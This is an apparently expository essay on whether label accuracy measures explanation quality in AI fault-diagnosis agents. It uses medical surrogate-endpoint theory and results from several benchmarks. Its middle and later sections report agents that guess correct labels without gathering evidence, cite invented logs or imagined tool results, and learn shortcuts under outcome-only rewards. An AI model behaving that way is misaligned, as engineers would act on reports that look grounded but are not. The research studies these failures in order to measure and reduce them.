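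In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Exact matching against a reference answer, the method behind label accuracy, contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise developers to measure the components of a complex ability separately. For diagnosis, that would mean separate scores for the label, the route and the evidence.

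### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has a stricter test for proxies. Waiting for patients in a trial to die or relapse can take many years, so researchers often measure something earlier, such as whether a tumour has shrunk. This earlier measure is called a surrogate endpoint and, like a label, it is attractive because it is cheaper and quicker to use.

It is not enough for a surrogate to correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. This holds, broadly, if the surrogate carries information about the outcome and if, once the surrogate is known, the outcome no longer depends on which treatment a patient received. With labels as the surrogate, explanations as the outcome and systems as the treatments, the second condition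 reads:

P(G | L, system) = P(G | L)

For label accuracy to rank systems by explanation quality, a correct label must be equally likely to come with a good explanation in every system, and so must an incorrect label. Suppose that incorrect labels never come with causally correct explanations and that correct labels come with them with a fixed probability *c*. Then P(G) = *c* × P(L) for every system, and accuracy ranks the systems correctly for any *c* above zero. Systems A and B violate the condition because a correct label comes with a causally correct explanation 62.5% of the time in one and 92.9% in the other.

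Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. The treatments must not affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, and diagnosis systems have many such paths. Telling a system to quote the log line behind each claim might improve its explanations without changing any labels, so label accuracy would stay the same. Training it on the category names might raise label accuracy without improving the explanations. Accuracy is a more plausible surrogate for comparing two versions of one system that differ only in how much telemetry they can search. Better evidence should improve both the label and the explanation, but researchers would still need to check that it does.

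### Correlation across cases and across models

In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) separate two questions that a single correlation can fail to distinguish: whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. In operable breast cancer, the answers differ. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared after drug treatment before surgery had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

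One reason for the mismatch is that the same factor can affect both measures. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both whatever the drug does. In diagnosis, easy failures tend to get both a correct label and a good explanation, so the two are correlated across cases even if a change that improves the labels does not improve the explanations. Within each of Systems A and B, good explanations occur only with correct labels, but the more accurate system has fewer good explanations.

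The relevant correlation between label accuracy and explanation quality depends on the decision. An engineer who has confirmed a label and is deciding whether to believe the explanation needs the correlation across cases within that one model. A buyer choosing between models, or a developer judging an update, needs to know whether more accurate systems also tend to give better explanations.

A correlation between label accuracy and explanation quality across models is weak evidence that a correct label indicates a good explanation, because better models tend to be better at most things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on capability tests often agreed as closely when the tests were meant to measure different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as when they were meant to measure the same one. Rankings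 on one test of social bias agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A shared format, such as multiple choice, sometimes affected agreement more than a shared concept did.

*Video-HOCA*'s results show how misleading a correlation between label and explanation scores can be. Ranking its 20 models by category score and by explanation score, each averaged over the two branches, gives a rank correlation of 0.46. Replacing the category score with the score for judging whether a video is physically possible raises the correlation to 0.84. This increase does not show that a yes-or-no verdict reveals more about an explanation than the category does. The verdict score probably tracks general ability better, while the category score also reflects trouble with the category scheme or the format.

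Even a well-supported surrogate can lose its value when circumstances change. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on time to progression explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival in ten older trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials, by which time patients had more treatments available after progression. A link between label accuracy and explanation quality measured on last year's models may weaken similarly once developers train models differently. Disease-free survival, by contrast, has been a successful surrogate in drug treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, where effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using it might halve the length of a trial. That case stands out because researchers had both measurements from several trials and compared them.

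### What happens when training rewards the label

Training on a proxy, unlike measuring it, changes the system. A reward for correct labels, such as those used for IAD-R1 and OmniAD, raises P(L) whether or not the new correct labels come with good explanations.

In a simple model of training, sound reasoning leads to the right label with probability *p* and unsound reasoning with probability *q*, so sound responses receive *p* − *q* more reward on average. If *p* is 0.9 and unsound reasoning is a random guess among five categories, the advantage is 0.7 and training strongly favours sound reasoning. If unsound reasoning instead uses a shortcut that succeeds 85% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.05, and if the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, training favours the shortcut.

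*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues for rewarding answers by assuming that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a correct answer. It acknowledges that this assumption may fail when a model's existing biases happen to produce right answers, and that training can then reinforce the wrong reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that if the task's structure meets a certain condition, training that rewards only outcomes recovers the correct intermediate steps. But if the model starts out weak, so many errors may follow a correct step that the step is rarely rewarded, and training can converge to a worse solution.

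A model's accuracy can improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes training on problems that combine images and text, with rewards only for final answers. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the rate at which the written reasoning failed to match the answer also rose, from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. A reward that ranked responses on more than the final answer improved accuracy and reduced the mismatch.

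A mismatch of this kind is visible in the text, but other damage may not be. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that a third party can check from reasoning that the answer depends on. The second property is close to faithfulness. A model can give a checkable argument that had no influence on its answer, or rely on steps too vague for anyone to check. Outcome rewards did not reliably produce either property, but training first on a small set of high-quality examples substantially improved both. IAD-R1's training also began with written examples, so its label rewards may have done less harm than they would have alone.

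### When outcome rewards can produce sound steps

A model can nevertheless learn from labels to find errors in reasoning under the right conditions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check solutions to mathematical problems. The model reads a solution divided into steps, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on that last judgement.

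After training on 3,200 solutions without step labels, one four-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and another's rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Ordinary training to solve problems, also with rewards for right answers, left the first model's score almost unchanged at 62.8. The gain therefore came from rewarding a task in which checking the steps helps to reach the verdict.

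Fan and colleagues support the result with a theorem. Let D be whether the solution is in fact correct, Y the true validity of its steps, R the model's internal representation of the input before it writes anything, and Z the reasoning it writes. H stands for uncertainty in bits and I for the information that one thing gives about another. P_e is the share of wrong verdicts, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Then

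I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is what the written reasoning reveals about the validity of the steps, beyond what R already contains. The proof has two stages:

1. The model derives its verdict from R and Z. If the verdict is seldom wrong, R and Z together leave little doubt about D, at most H_b(P_e). Z must therefore supply whatever R lacked, which is at least H(D | R) − H_b(P_e).
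2. Part of that information about D might have nothing to do with the steps. That part cannot exceed the doubt about D that remains once the steps' validity is known, H(D | Y, R). Subtracting it leaves the information about the steps.

Suppose that reading the input leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, that 5% of verdicts are wrong (0.29 bits), and that knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The reasoning then carries at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps. If a pattern in the input hints at the verdict and reduces the initial uncertainty to 0.3 bits, the lower bound becomes negative, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the reasoning carries any information about the steps.

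Even when its conditions hold, the theorem can guarantee at most one bit of information about the steps, because a yes-or-no verdict carries no more than that. Identifying which of eight steps first goes wrong, or that none does, can take 3.2 bits. Reasoning that consisted only of the words "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the inequality, because it reveals that some step is invalid. The experiments, more than the theorem, show that models learned to locate errors. Two annotators checked 60 outputs of the first model. The model had located the first error correctly in 47, and its reasons were accurate in 38 of those, so about one in five correct locations came with inaccurate reasons.

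In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result from the stronger assumption that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, a model that fits the outcome labels as well as possible also classifies the steps correctly. In practice, it matters how the step scores are combined. When Jia and colleagues scored a solution by its single most suspicious point, the model soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of the solution, so it was scoring outcomes instead of steps.

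Diagnosis often fails these conditions. Under the weakest-link assumption, a correct label is a sign that the whole chain is correct. That requires P(L and not G) to be zero, which is the point in dispute. In the web shop example, the wrong-route explanation gave the customers' connection as the cause and still reached the correct label, "network delay". Because such errors don't change the label, a correct label is weak evidence that the steps are correct. A correct answer is stronger evidence in mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong and a number is harder to reach by accident than one of a few categories.

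The label may also be easy to predict from the symptoms. If slow pages and idle processors nearly always mean a network delay in the test set, a model can give the correct label without reasoning about the fault. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts on whether a solution was wrong improved quickly, while its ability to find the wrong steps peaked early and then declined. They suspect it learned to predict the verdict without fully checking the steps. Other models improved at both tasks.

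Their results on AI agents' transcripts are the closest to root cause analysis. The three models gained 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding an agent's first error, though one lost 3.2 points on one of the four task sets. Agents often fail because they omit an action, gather too little evidence or explore without result, and in these cases no single step is clearly invalid. Investigations of software failures can go wrong in the same ways.

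The theorem also requires the reasoning to come before the label and contribute to it, so it does not apply to a system that writes its label first and explains it afterwards.

Test designers can make a correct label stronger evidence of a good explanation by choosing faults that share their obvious symptoms, such as a network delay and a failing database disk in the web shop. On a balanced set of such pairs, a model that relies only on those symptoms will be right about half the time, while one that compares the two query timings can tell the faults apart.

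## Tests with injected faults: was the cause traced or guessed?

Pairs of similar faults reveal a shortcut only indirectly, by lowering accuracy. Fault injection also allows a more direct test, because researchers know the cause and can trace the evidence that connects it to the symptom. They can then compare the agent's investigation with that evidence to see whether the agent had grounds for a correct diagnosis.

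### From a known cause to a known path

The original OpenRCA benchmark scores only the root cause, so it cannot distinguish a traced cause from a guessed one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* criticizes root cause metrics in general for the same reason. In some systems, the answer and the explanation come from different components. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes GALA, in which statistical methods rank the suspects and language models mainly reorder the list and elaborate on it. GALA's accuracy depends heavily on the statistical ranking, so a high score is weak evidence about the text that the language models add.

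Fang and colleagues argue that datasets without paths largely reduce root cause analysis to pattern matching. For OpenRCA 2.0 they developed PAVE, a labelling method that starts from the injected fault and works forward from cause to effect, one step at a time. In the web shop example, someone working backwards from the slow pages would have to consider the customers' connection, the processors, the database and the network. Someone who already knows about the delayed link only has to check in the telemetry whether the delay shows up in the query times and then in the page times.

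Fang and colleagues labelled 500 cases this way and tested 11 models on them. A case can have more than one root cause, so the result depends on how strictly they score the answer.

| Requirement | Share of cases, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
| At least one correct service, on a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |

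The last two rows differ only in whether they require a verified path. In about 19% of the cases where a model named a correct service, it did not connect that service to the symptom by such a path. The requirement behind the 76.0% is also lenient, because an agent that listed every service would always meet it. "Label accuracy" on this benchmark could mean 21% or 76%, and neither figure takes the evidence into account.

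*Beyond Fault Localization* found a similar gap using paths marked by hand. Agents were better at naming the components on a path than the links between them. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from PAVE's way of drawing paths.

### Counting the evidence an agent inspected

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) studies agents that diagnose data pipelines, the chains of database tables and programs that turn raw records into reports. A pipeline can run without raising an error and still produce a wrong figure.

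A program first maps each pipeline as a graph. The nodes are objects such as tables, columns, tests, logs and incident reports, and the edges are relations such as "this table is computed from that one". Kwok and colleagues then inject a fault, for instance by renaming a column or duplicating records, rerun the pipeline and collect the symptom. The graph and the known location of the fault give the evidence path, so nobody has to label it by hand.

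Let *v*\* be the faulty object, *v* the object the agent blames, π\* the set of objects on the accepted evidence path, and *V* the set of objects the agent inspected. For a single diagnosis:

- Root-cause accuracy: RC = 1 if *v* = *v*\*, otherwise 0
- Evidence recall: ER = |*V* ∩ π\*| / |π\*|
- Unsupported correct diagnosis: RC = 1 and ER < 0.5

In practice the agent must also name the right type of fault. Over many diagnoses, the unsupported rate is the share of *correct* diagnoses with an evidence recall below one half:

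Unsupported rate = P(ER < 0.5 | RC = 1)

Multiplying accuracy by one minus this rate gives supported accuracy, the share of all attempts that are both correct and supported.

In the worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test has failed. The fault is in a table of exchange rates, where a shifted date makes the pipeline use the previous day's rates. The error enters the payments table when the pipeline converts payments to dollars, then passes through the revenue table to the dashboard. The accepted evidence path consists of the rates, payments and revenue tables. To make guessing harder, the case also includes a harmless copy of the payments data and an incident report in which the dashboard is wrongly listed as the cause.

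In an example from Kwok and colleagues, two agents correctly blame the exchange-rate table, so both get full marks for accuracy. The first inspected the rates and payments and traced the dependencies between the tables, so its evidence recall is 1. The second read only the dashboard figure and a log before guessing, so its diagnosis is unsupported. Kwok and colleagues put its recall at one third, but it should be zero because neither item is on their own list of the path.

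### Where the unsupported diagnoses came from

In the main test, seven models each attempted 64 tasks twice. Average accuracy was 48%, and the average unsupported rate was 18%. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 68.8% of attempts and had an unsupported rate of 14.8%. Grok 4.5 was right in 30.5% and had an unsupported rate of 23.1%. Across the seven models, the unsupported rate did not clearly rise or fall with accuracy.

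These seven models rank in the same order by accuracy and by supported accuracy, so label accuracy was an adequate proxy for ranking them. Among smaller open models, Qwen2.5-14B was right more often than Qwen3.5-35B (35 against 31 of 128 attempts) but had fewer supported correct diagnoses (26 against 28). These differences are too small to establish which model is better on either measure.

Unsupported diagnoses averaged 18%, but the rate varied widely by type of fault. In a comparison of eight models, 73% of correct diagnoses of renamed columns were unsupported, compared with 33% for missing values, 6% for tables joined on the wrong column and almost none for the other types. A renamed column makes the next program in the pipeline fail with an error message that contains the column's name, so an agent can copy the answer from the message without looking at the table where the change happened.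 In a pilot study, GPT-5 diagnosed every renamed column correctly but inspected only 37% of the evidence path on average, and 92% of its attempts were unsupported.

When values were missing, agents named the right type of fault in 93% of attempts but identified the right object in only 6%. Many anomaly benchmarks score only the fault type, so they would have counted 93% of these diagnoses as correct.

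The main test had 75 unsupported correct diagnoses, all among the 326 correct diagnoses of failures that showed up as an error or a failed test. All 105 correct diagnoses of silent errors were supported. The exchange-rate case illustrates the scoring well, but it is a silent error, so it is not typical of the cases in which agents guessed.

To test whether the wording of the symptom revealed the cause, Kwok and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a vague description of each failure and withheld the detailed logs. In 20 attempts under each condition, correct diagnoses fell from seven to two, unsupported correct diagnoses fell from three to none, and average evidence recall rose from 81% to 90%. Since only three of the original seven correct diagnoses were unsupported, the vaguer description must have removed information that a proper investigation needs, as well as the clues that made guessing possible.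 In a separate trial, withholding the logs but keeping the precise symptom barely changed GPT-5's accuracy (43% to 42%), which suggests that the useful clue was in the description.

Accuracy also fell as the number of steps between cause and symptom grew. In the pilot, GPT-5 was right in 88% of cases at one step and 67% at three, while GPT-4o mini fell from 38% to 6%. In the main test, accuracy approached zero at five steps, though few cases were that long. These figures show that distant causes are harder to find, but not that correct answers about them are more often guesses.

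A successful repair was no better evidence of understanding. Kwok and colleagues applied simple patches, such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicates, without diagnosing the fault. The patches restored the expected output in 51% of 53 tasks but pointed to the faulty object in only 6%.

### Training agents to look for evidence

The same scores can also be used to train models. Kwok and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, in several ways and tested each version on the same batch of about 500 attempts at tasks held back from training, so easier tasks cannot explain the differences between the versions.

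| Training | Accuracy | Supported share of correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 83.7% |
| Imitating well-supported investigations | 17.1% | 47.9% |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 22.7% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an evidence reward | 36.7% | 94.6% |

For reinforcement learning, the model made 12 attempts at each task. A program scored each attempt by the formula

*R* = *c* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ × ER) − *w*₃ × *d*

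where *c* is 1 for a correct answer, *d* is 1 if the agent blamed a planted false suspect, and the weights *w* are constants. Of two correct attempts, the one that inspected more of the path earned more. A reward for the label alone would have scored them equally.

In another experiment, training the same model to imitate investigations that had inspected the whole evidence path raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1%. Supported correct diagnoses stayed at about 21% of all attempts, so the entire gain came from unsupported correct diagnoses. Judged by accuracy alone, the agent would have seemed much better at tracing faults. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the short examples taught the model to answer decisively but not to find the evidence in new cases.

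The result for the evidence reward also needs a control, because the reward includes the quantity that defines support. The model might have just learned to open more of the objects that earn points. Kwok and colleagues therefore trained a version with a reward for correct answers only. On renamed columns, its unsupported rate fell from 62% to 29%, compared with 21% for the version with the evidence reward. Most of the improvement therefore occurred without rewarding evidence. Attempts that follow the evidence are probably right more often, so a reward for correct answers also favours them.

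This result counts against a blanket objection to label rewards, but it holds only if the model already investigates properly some of the time. Qwen2.5-14B almost never did so on renamed columns, so its groups of attempts contained no supported diagnosis to reinforce. Even with the evidence reward, its unsupported rate fell only from 27.6% to 26.3%.

It is less clear how far the gains extend. Qwen3-30B's unsupported rate for renamed columns fell from 72% to 38% on one pipeline it had not trained on and from 77% to 61% on another. A related training procedure made little difference to the stronger Qwen3.6-27B on the 64 tasks of the main test, where its supported correct diagnoses rose from 65 to 67 in 127 attempts.

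### Inspecting evidence and relying on it

An agent can open a table and ignore its contents. To test how much the inspected evidence affected the diagnoses, Kwok and colleagues reran 55 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Whenever a tool call first reached an object on the evidence path, a program replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. The agent changed only two of the 17 diagnoses that had been correct and supported.

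The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, or it may never have needed it. The test cannot distinguish these cases, and without a second run in which nothing was hidden, even the two changes could be due to chance. Evidence recall therefore measures what an agent looked at, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

A model can also inspect all the relevant evidence and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In a set of tasks built from database users' real problems, GPT-5 mini inspected every object on the evidence path in all 20 attempts but blamed the wrong object in 11.

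The threshold of 0.5 is also a choice, and it strongly affects the unsupported rate. In a pool of 20,026 attempts that extended well beyond the main test, the rate was 0.5% with a threshold of 0.2, 41% with 0.5 and 70% with 0.6. The ranking of fault types by unsupported rate was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between thresholds. The finding that guessing is more common with renamed columns is therefore more reliable than the figure of 18%.

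Finally, the score is based on only one evidence path per task, and an agent may reach the cause by another sound route. Kwok and colleagues reconstructed the graphs and found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a shortest route from symptom to cause could cover less than half of the accepted path. They have designed an expert review to check whether low-recall diagnoses lack sufficient evidence, but have so far tried it only with simulated experts.

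### Allowing several routes to the cause

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) allow for alternative routes in *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of 754 failures of 57 types. The failures occur in two test applications, an online shop with 11 services and a ticket-booking system with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines. After confirming that an injected fault had taken effect, Wang, Yu and colleagues recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned, so every agent can choose its own checks while investigating exactly the same failure.

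For each case, annotators listed the facts that an investigation should establish and joined them with "and" and "or". In one case, the shop's currency service receives no traffic. The rule that directs traffic to it accepts only programs with two particular tags, and the running programs have just one of them. The relevant facts are:

- *M*₁: the rule finds no program to send traffic to
- *M*₂: the rule requires both tags
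- *M*₃: the running programs lack one of the tags
- *M*₄: a configuration file shows both the rule and the programs' tags

The evidence is complete if the agent has established *M*₁ and either *M*₄ or both *M*₂ and *M*₃. The agent can read the configuration file or compare the rule with the programs, using any tool that reveals the relevant fact.

The partial coverage score averages the items joined by "and" and takes the highest value among those joined by "or". An agent that establishes only *M*₁ and *M*₂ scores (1 + max(0, ½))/2 = 0.75. That would pass a threshold of one half, even though the agent has not checked the programs' tags and so has not confirmed the mismatch it reports. Wang, Yu and colleagues count evidence as complete only at a score of 1.

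By this stricter standard, label accuracy was a poor measure of how well some models investigated. The table shows shares of all cases on the online shop. An answer is right if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault.

| Model | Right answer | Right, evidence complete | Right, evidence incomplete | Wrong, evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 35% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 56% | 16% | 8% |
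| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 33% | 9% | 22% |

GPT-5 is 26 points more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but its lead shrinks to two points when a correct diagnosis must also have complete evidence. Under the same requirement, Qwen3.5-27B's lead over GPT-5 grows from four points to 21. GPT-5 often reaches the correct diagnosis without complete evidence, while Qwen3-14B often collects everything it needs and then draws the wrong conclusion. Across all 11 models, accuracy and the share of investigations with complete evidence have a rank correlation of 0.76 on this application, but GPT-5 ranks fourth on accuracy and ninth on evidence.

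Accuracy can also stay level while investigations get worse. On the ticket-booking system, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the cases rated easy and 89% of the medium ones, but its evidence was complete in 60% of the easy cases and only 24% of the medium ones.

These figures would be unreliable if the annotators had overlooked many valid routes to the cause. Wang, Yu and colleagues checked this by reading 100 investigations by three models that had ended in a right answer with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative log message or event without tracing its source. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault and the agent had guessed. In only five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route missing from the annotations.

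A right answer with incomplete evidence can still be a reasonable inference. In one case that Wang, Yu and colleagues describe separately from this check, a service could not reach its database. The agent saw that the service was set to use port 34001 and that connections to that port failed, and it correctly reported that the port number was wrong. It never looked up the port the database actually used, 3306, but an engineer could complete the diagnosis with that one lookup.

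In another case, the response time of the shop's product catalogue had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The agent blamed an artificial delay in the program's code without opening the code, which did contain an instruction to wait three seconds. The list of permitted fault types that agents receive at the start includes "artificial delay in code", so the agent may have been able to guess the answer from the symptom and the list. Both cases count as incomplete, although the wrong-port diagnosis had far better support. Wang, Yu and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that anyone about to repair a system should first verify the faulty part directly.

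Changing how an agent works can improve its evidence without improving its labels. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of organising an investigation, using the same language model, GLM-5.1. On the online shop, the model was right in 84% of cases both when it reviewed its own diagnosis and when it ran inside the coding tool OpenCode, but its evidence was complete much more often with OpenCode (81% against 68%). The two measures can also favour different methods. On the ticket-booking system, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right more often with a written troubleshooting guide than with examples of past investigations (61% against 58%), but its evidence was complete less often (39% against 48%).

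None of these scores measures the quality of a written explanation. Agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* submit only a component and a fault type, and *DataTrace* scores the objects that an agent inspected. An agent with complete evidence might still describe the spread of the fault wrongly, while one that stopped early might describe it correctly from general knowledge, though it could not have confirmed its account from the data. The tests measure whether an agent had grounds for a causally correct explanation. Accuracy remains an upper limit on the share of diagnoses that are both correct and backed by such grounds, and GPT-5's results on the online shop show that the true share can be about half that limit.

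### Injected faults and natural ones

Researchers choose which faults to inject, so the mix may not resemble the faults that occur in practice. Kwok and colleagues compared their injected faults with 40 tasks built from real problems that database users had reported. In most of these tasks, a query ran without error but answered a different question from the one the user had in mind. In an earlier comparison of ten such incidents with injected faults in similar databases, no family of faults appeared in both sets.

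| Model | Accuracy, injected faults | Accuracy, user-reported faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The three models rank in the same order, but the gap between the top two grows from 27 points to 92. If accuracy can change this much with the kind of fault, the unsupported rate probably can too, especially since it was high for renamed columns and close to zero for most other injected faults.

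Injection also favours failures with a clear answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues discarded 46 of their 800 planned faults because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms, and kept only cases in which the tools could reveal every required fact. A real outage may involve several faults at once, and some telemetry may be missing. Even a careful engineer might then be unable to complete the evidence path, and the best explanation would name the causes still possible. A benchmark with one correct label per case gives no credit for that answer.

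## Audits of the reasoning behind right and wrong diagnoses

Evidence scores record what an agent looked at. To find out how the agent interpreted it, researchers read its transcript and classify the errors in its written reasoning. A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, so a judge model usually does most of the reading.

### Equal accuracy, unequal paths

The largest audit of this kind, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, covers 48,000 runs of six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. To isolate the models' reasoning, the researchers gave them a list of alerts instead of raw telemetry. A program generated the alerts from unusual metrics, logs and traces, and a hand-built graph recorded how services, machines and databases depended on one another. Each model had to propose three ranked hypotheses, each consisting of a faulty component, a fault type, a path through the graph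 from fault to symptom, and a justification.

The models worked in three ways. In the first, a model received the alerts and the whole graph and answered in a single pass. Under ReAct, a common design for agents, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that looked up parts of the graph. Under plan-and-execute, it wrote a plan and revised it along the way. The table shows results for first-ranked hypotheses on the first dataset, which has 152 faults of five types.

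| Model and workflow | Component and fault type both right | Path valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B), ReAct | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), ReAct | 27% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), single pass | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), single pass | 25% | 45% |

Under ReAct, the two models rank equally on label accuracy. But only about 1% of the smaller model's first hypotheses had a valid path, so more than nine in ten of its correct diagnoses must have included a path that does not exist in the system.

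One reason is that Qwen 3 (4B) explored the graph with its tools in only 23.4% of runs, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the other models. Under ReAct, a model started with the types of component and connection in the system but needed tools to find the actual connections, so any path Qwen 3 (4B) gave in the other runs was a guess. Valid paths were also far rarer than runs that explored the graph, so exploring it did not guarantee a valid path.

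The check counts a path as valid if every step follows a real connection in the graph, even if the fault never travelled along that path. In the web shop example, the wrong-route explanation could pass because the connection between customers and the web service exists. At least 35% of Llama 3.3's first hypotheses under ReAct combined a valid path with a wrong diagnosis. The check also rejects any path that skips an intermediate component, even if an engineer would understand it.

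On the second dataset, 148 faults from OpenRCA's online shop, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Under ReAct, Qwen 3 (4B) was exactly right in 2.4% of cases and its paths were valid in 1%, while Llama 3.3 was exactly right in 0.3% and its paths were valid in 54%.

Writing the graph as plain lists instead of nested JSON raised path validity by more than 15 points for Command R+, the largest model, but its effects on the other measures were mixed or negligible. Prentice's condition for surrogates rules out this kind of change, which alters the explanation without acting through the label.

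### How common reasoning failures are

To classify errors in the reasoning, the researchers read 30 outputs and drafted a list of failure types, then revised it over seven rounds of 20 outputs each. The final list has 16 types. The researchers then used GPT-5, which was not among the models under test, to check 3,073 transcripts for these failures.

| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
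|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Unsupported causal link | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Invented evidence | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Misread metric | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Cause dated after its effect | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Self-contradiction | 15% | 15% | 28% |
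| Blaming the component that reported the symptom | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Invalid logic | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| Arithmetic error | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Fixing on one hypothesis too early | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Excessive speculation | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Repetition without progress | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Imagined tool results treated as real | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Keeping a belief after contrary evidence | 0% | 5% | 13% |

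In about half of the transcripts, the model cited at least one alert, metric, log or trace that was not in its input, like the invented log line in the web shop example.

These rates overstate how often the leading diagnosis was badly argued. A failure counts if it occurs in any of the three hypotheses, and models had to supply three even when the evidence supported only one. The judge's instructions also distort comparisons between types of failure. Once the judge finds invented evidence in a hypothesis, it skips the remaining checks on that hypothesis, so some weak evidence and unsupported causal links go uncounted.

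Two of the researchers checked the judge on 30 transcripts and reported a kappa of 0.92, which is very high agreement. But a failure that affects 5% of transcripts would appear only once or twice among 30, so the check is weak evidence of how reliably the judge detects rarer failures. The judge also saw the correct answer. It was instructed not to mark a failure merely because the diagnosis was wrong, but it may still have examined wrong diagnoses more critically, which would exaggerate the link between bad reasoning and wrong labels.

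### Which failures go with wrong labels

For each failure, the researchers compared transcripts with and without it, using the risk difference:

RD = P(correct | failure present) − P(correct | failure absent)

Four failures by the model were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating itself without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. When any of these occurred, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. All four are failures in how the model searched, so a correct label is some evidence that the search went well. This partly supports using label accuracy as a proxy for explanation quality.

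Weak evidence, the most common failure, shows no such pattern. Transcripts with weak evidence contained a correct diagnosis slightly more often than those without it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* attributes this to the requirement for three hypotheses, since a model with a sound first answer may have had to add weak ones to reach three. The judge's stopping rule may also contribute. If all three hypotheses cite invented evidence, the judge never checks for weak evidence, so these poor transcripts are counted as having none. The data therefore cannot show whether a correct first diagnosis is more likely to have adequate evidence.

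Transcripts with imagined tool results or excessive speculation were at least 1.49 times as likely to contain a correct diagnosis under ReAct, but less than a quarter as likely under plan-and-execute. Most of the plan-and-execute runs with these failures also ended in an execution error, while few of the ReAct runs did. In both workflows, valid paths were at least 29 percentage points less common when either failure was present. Differences between models may partly explain why the failures went with better labels but worse paths under ReAct, because the Qwen models often produced such failures and were also relatively good at naming the fault.

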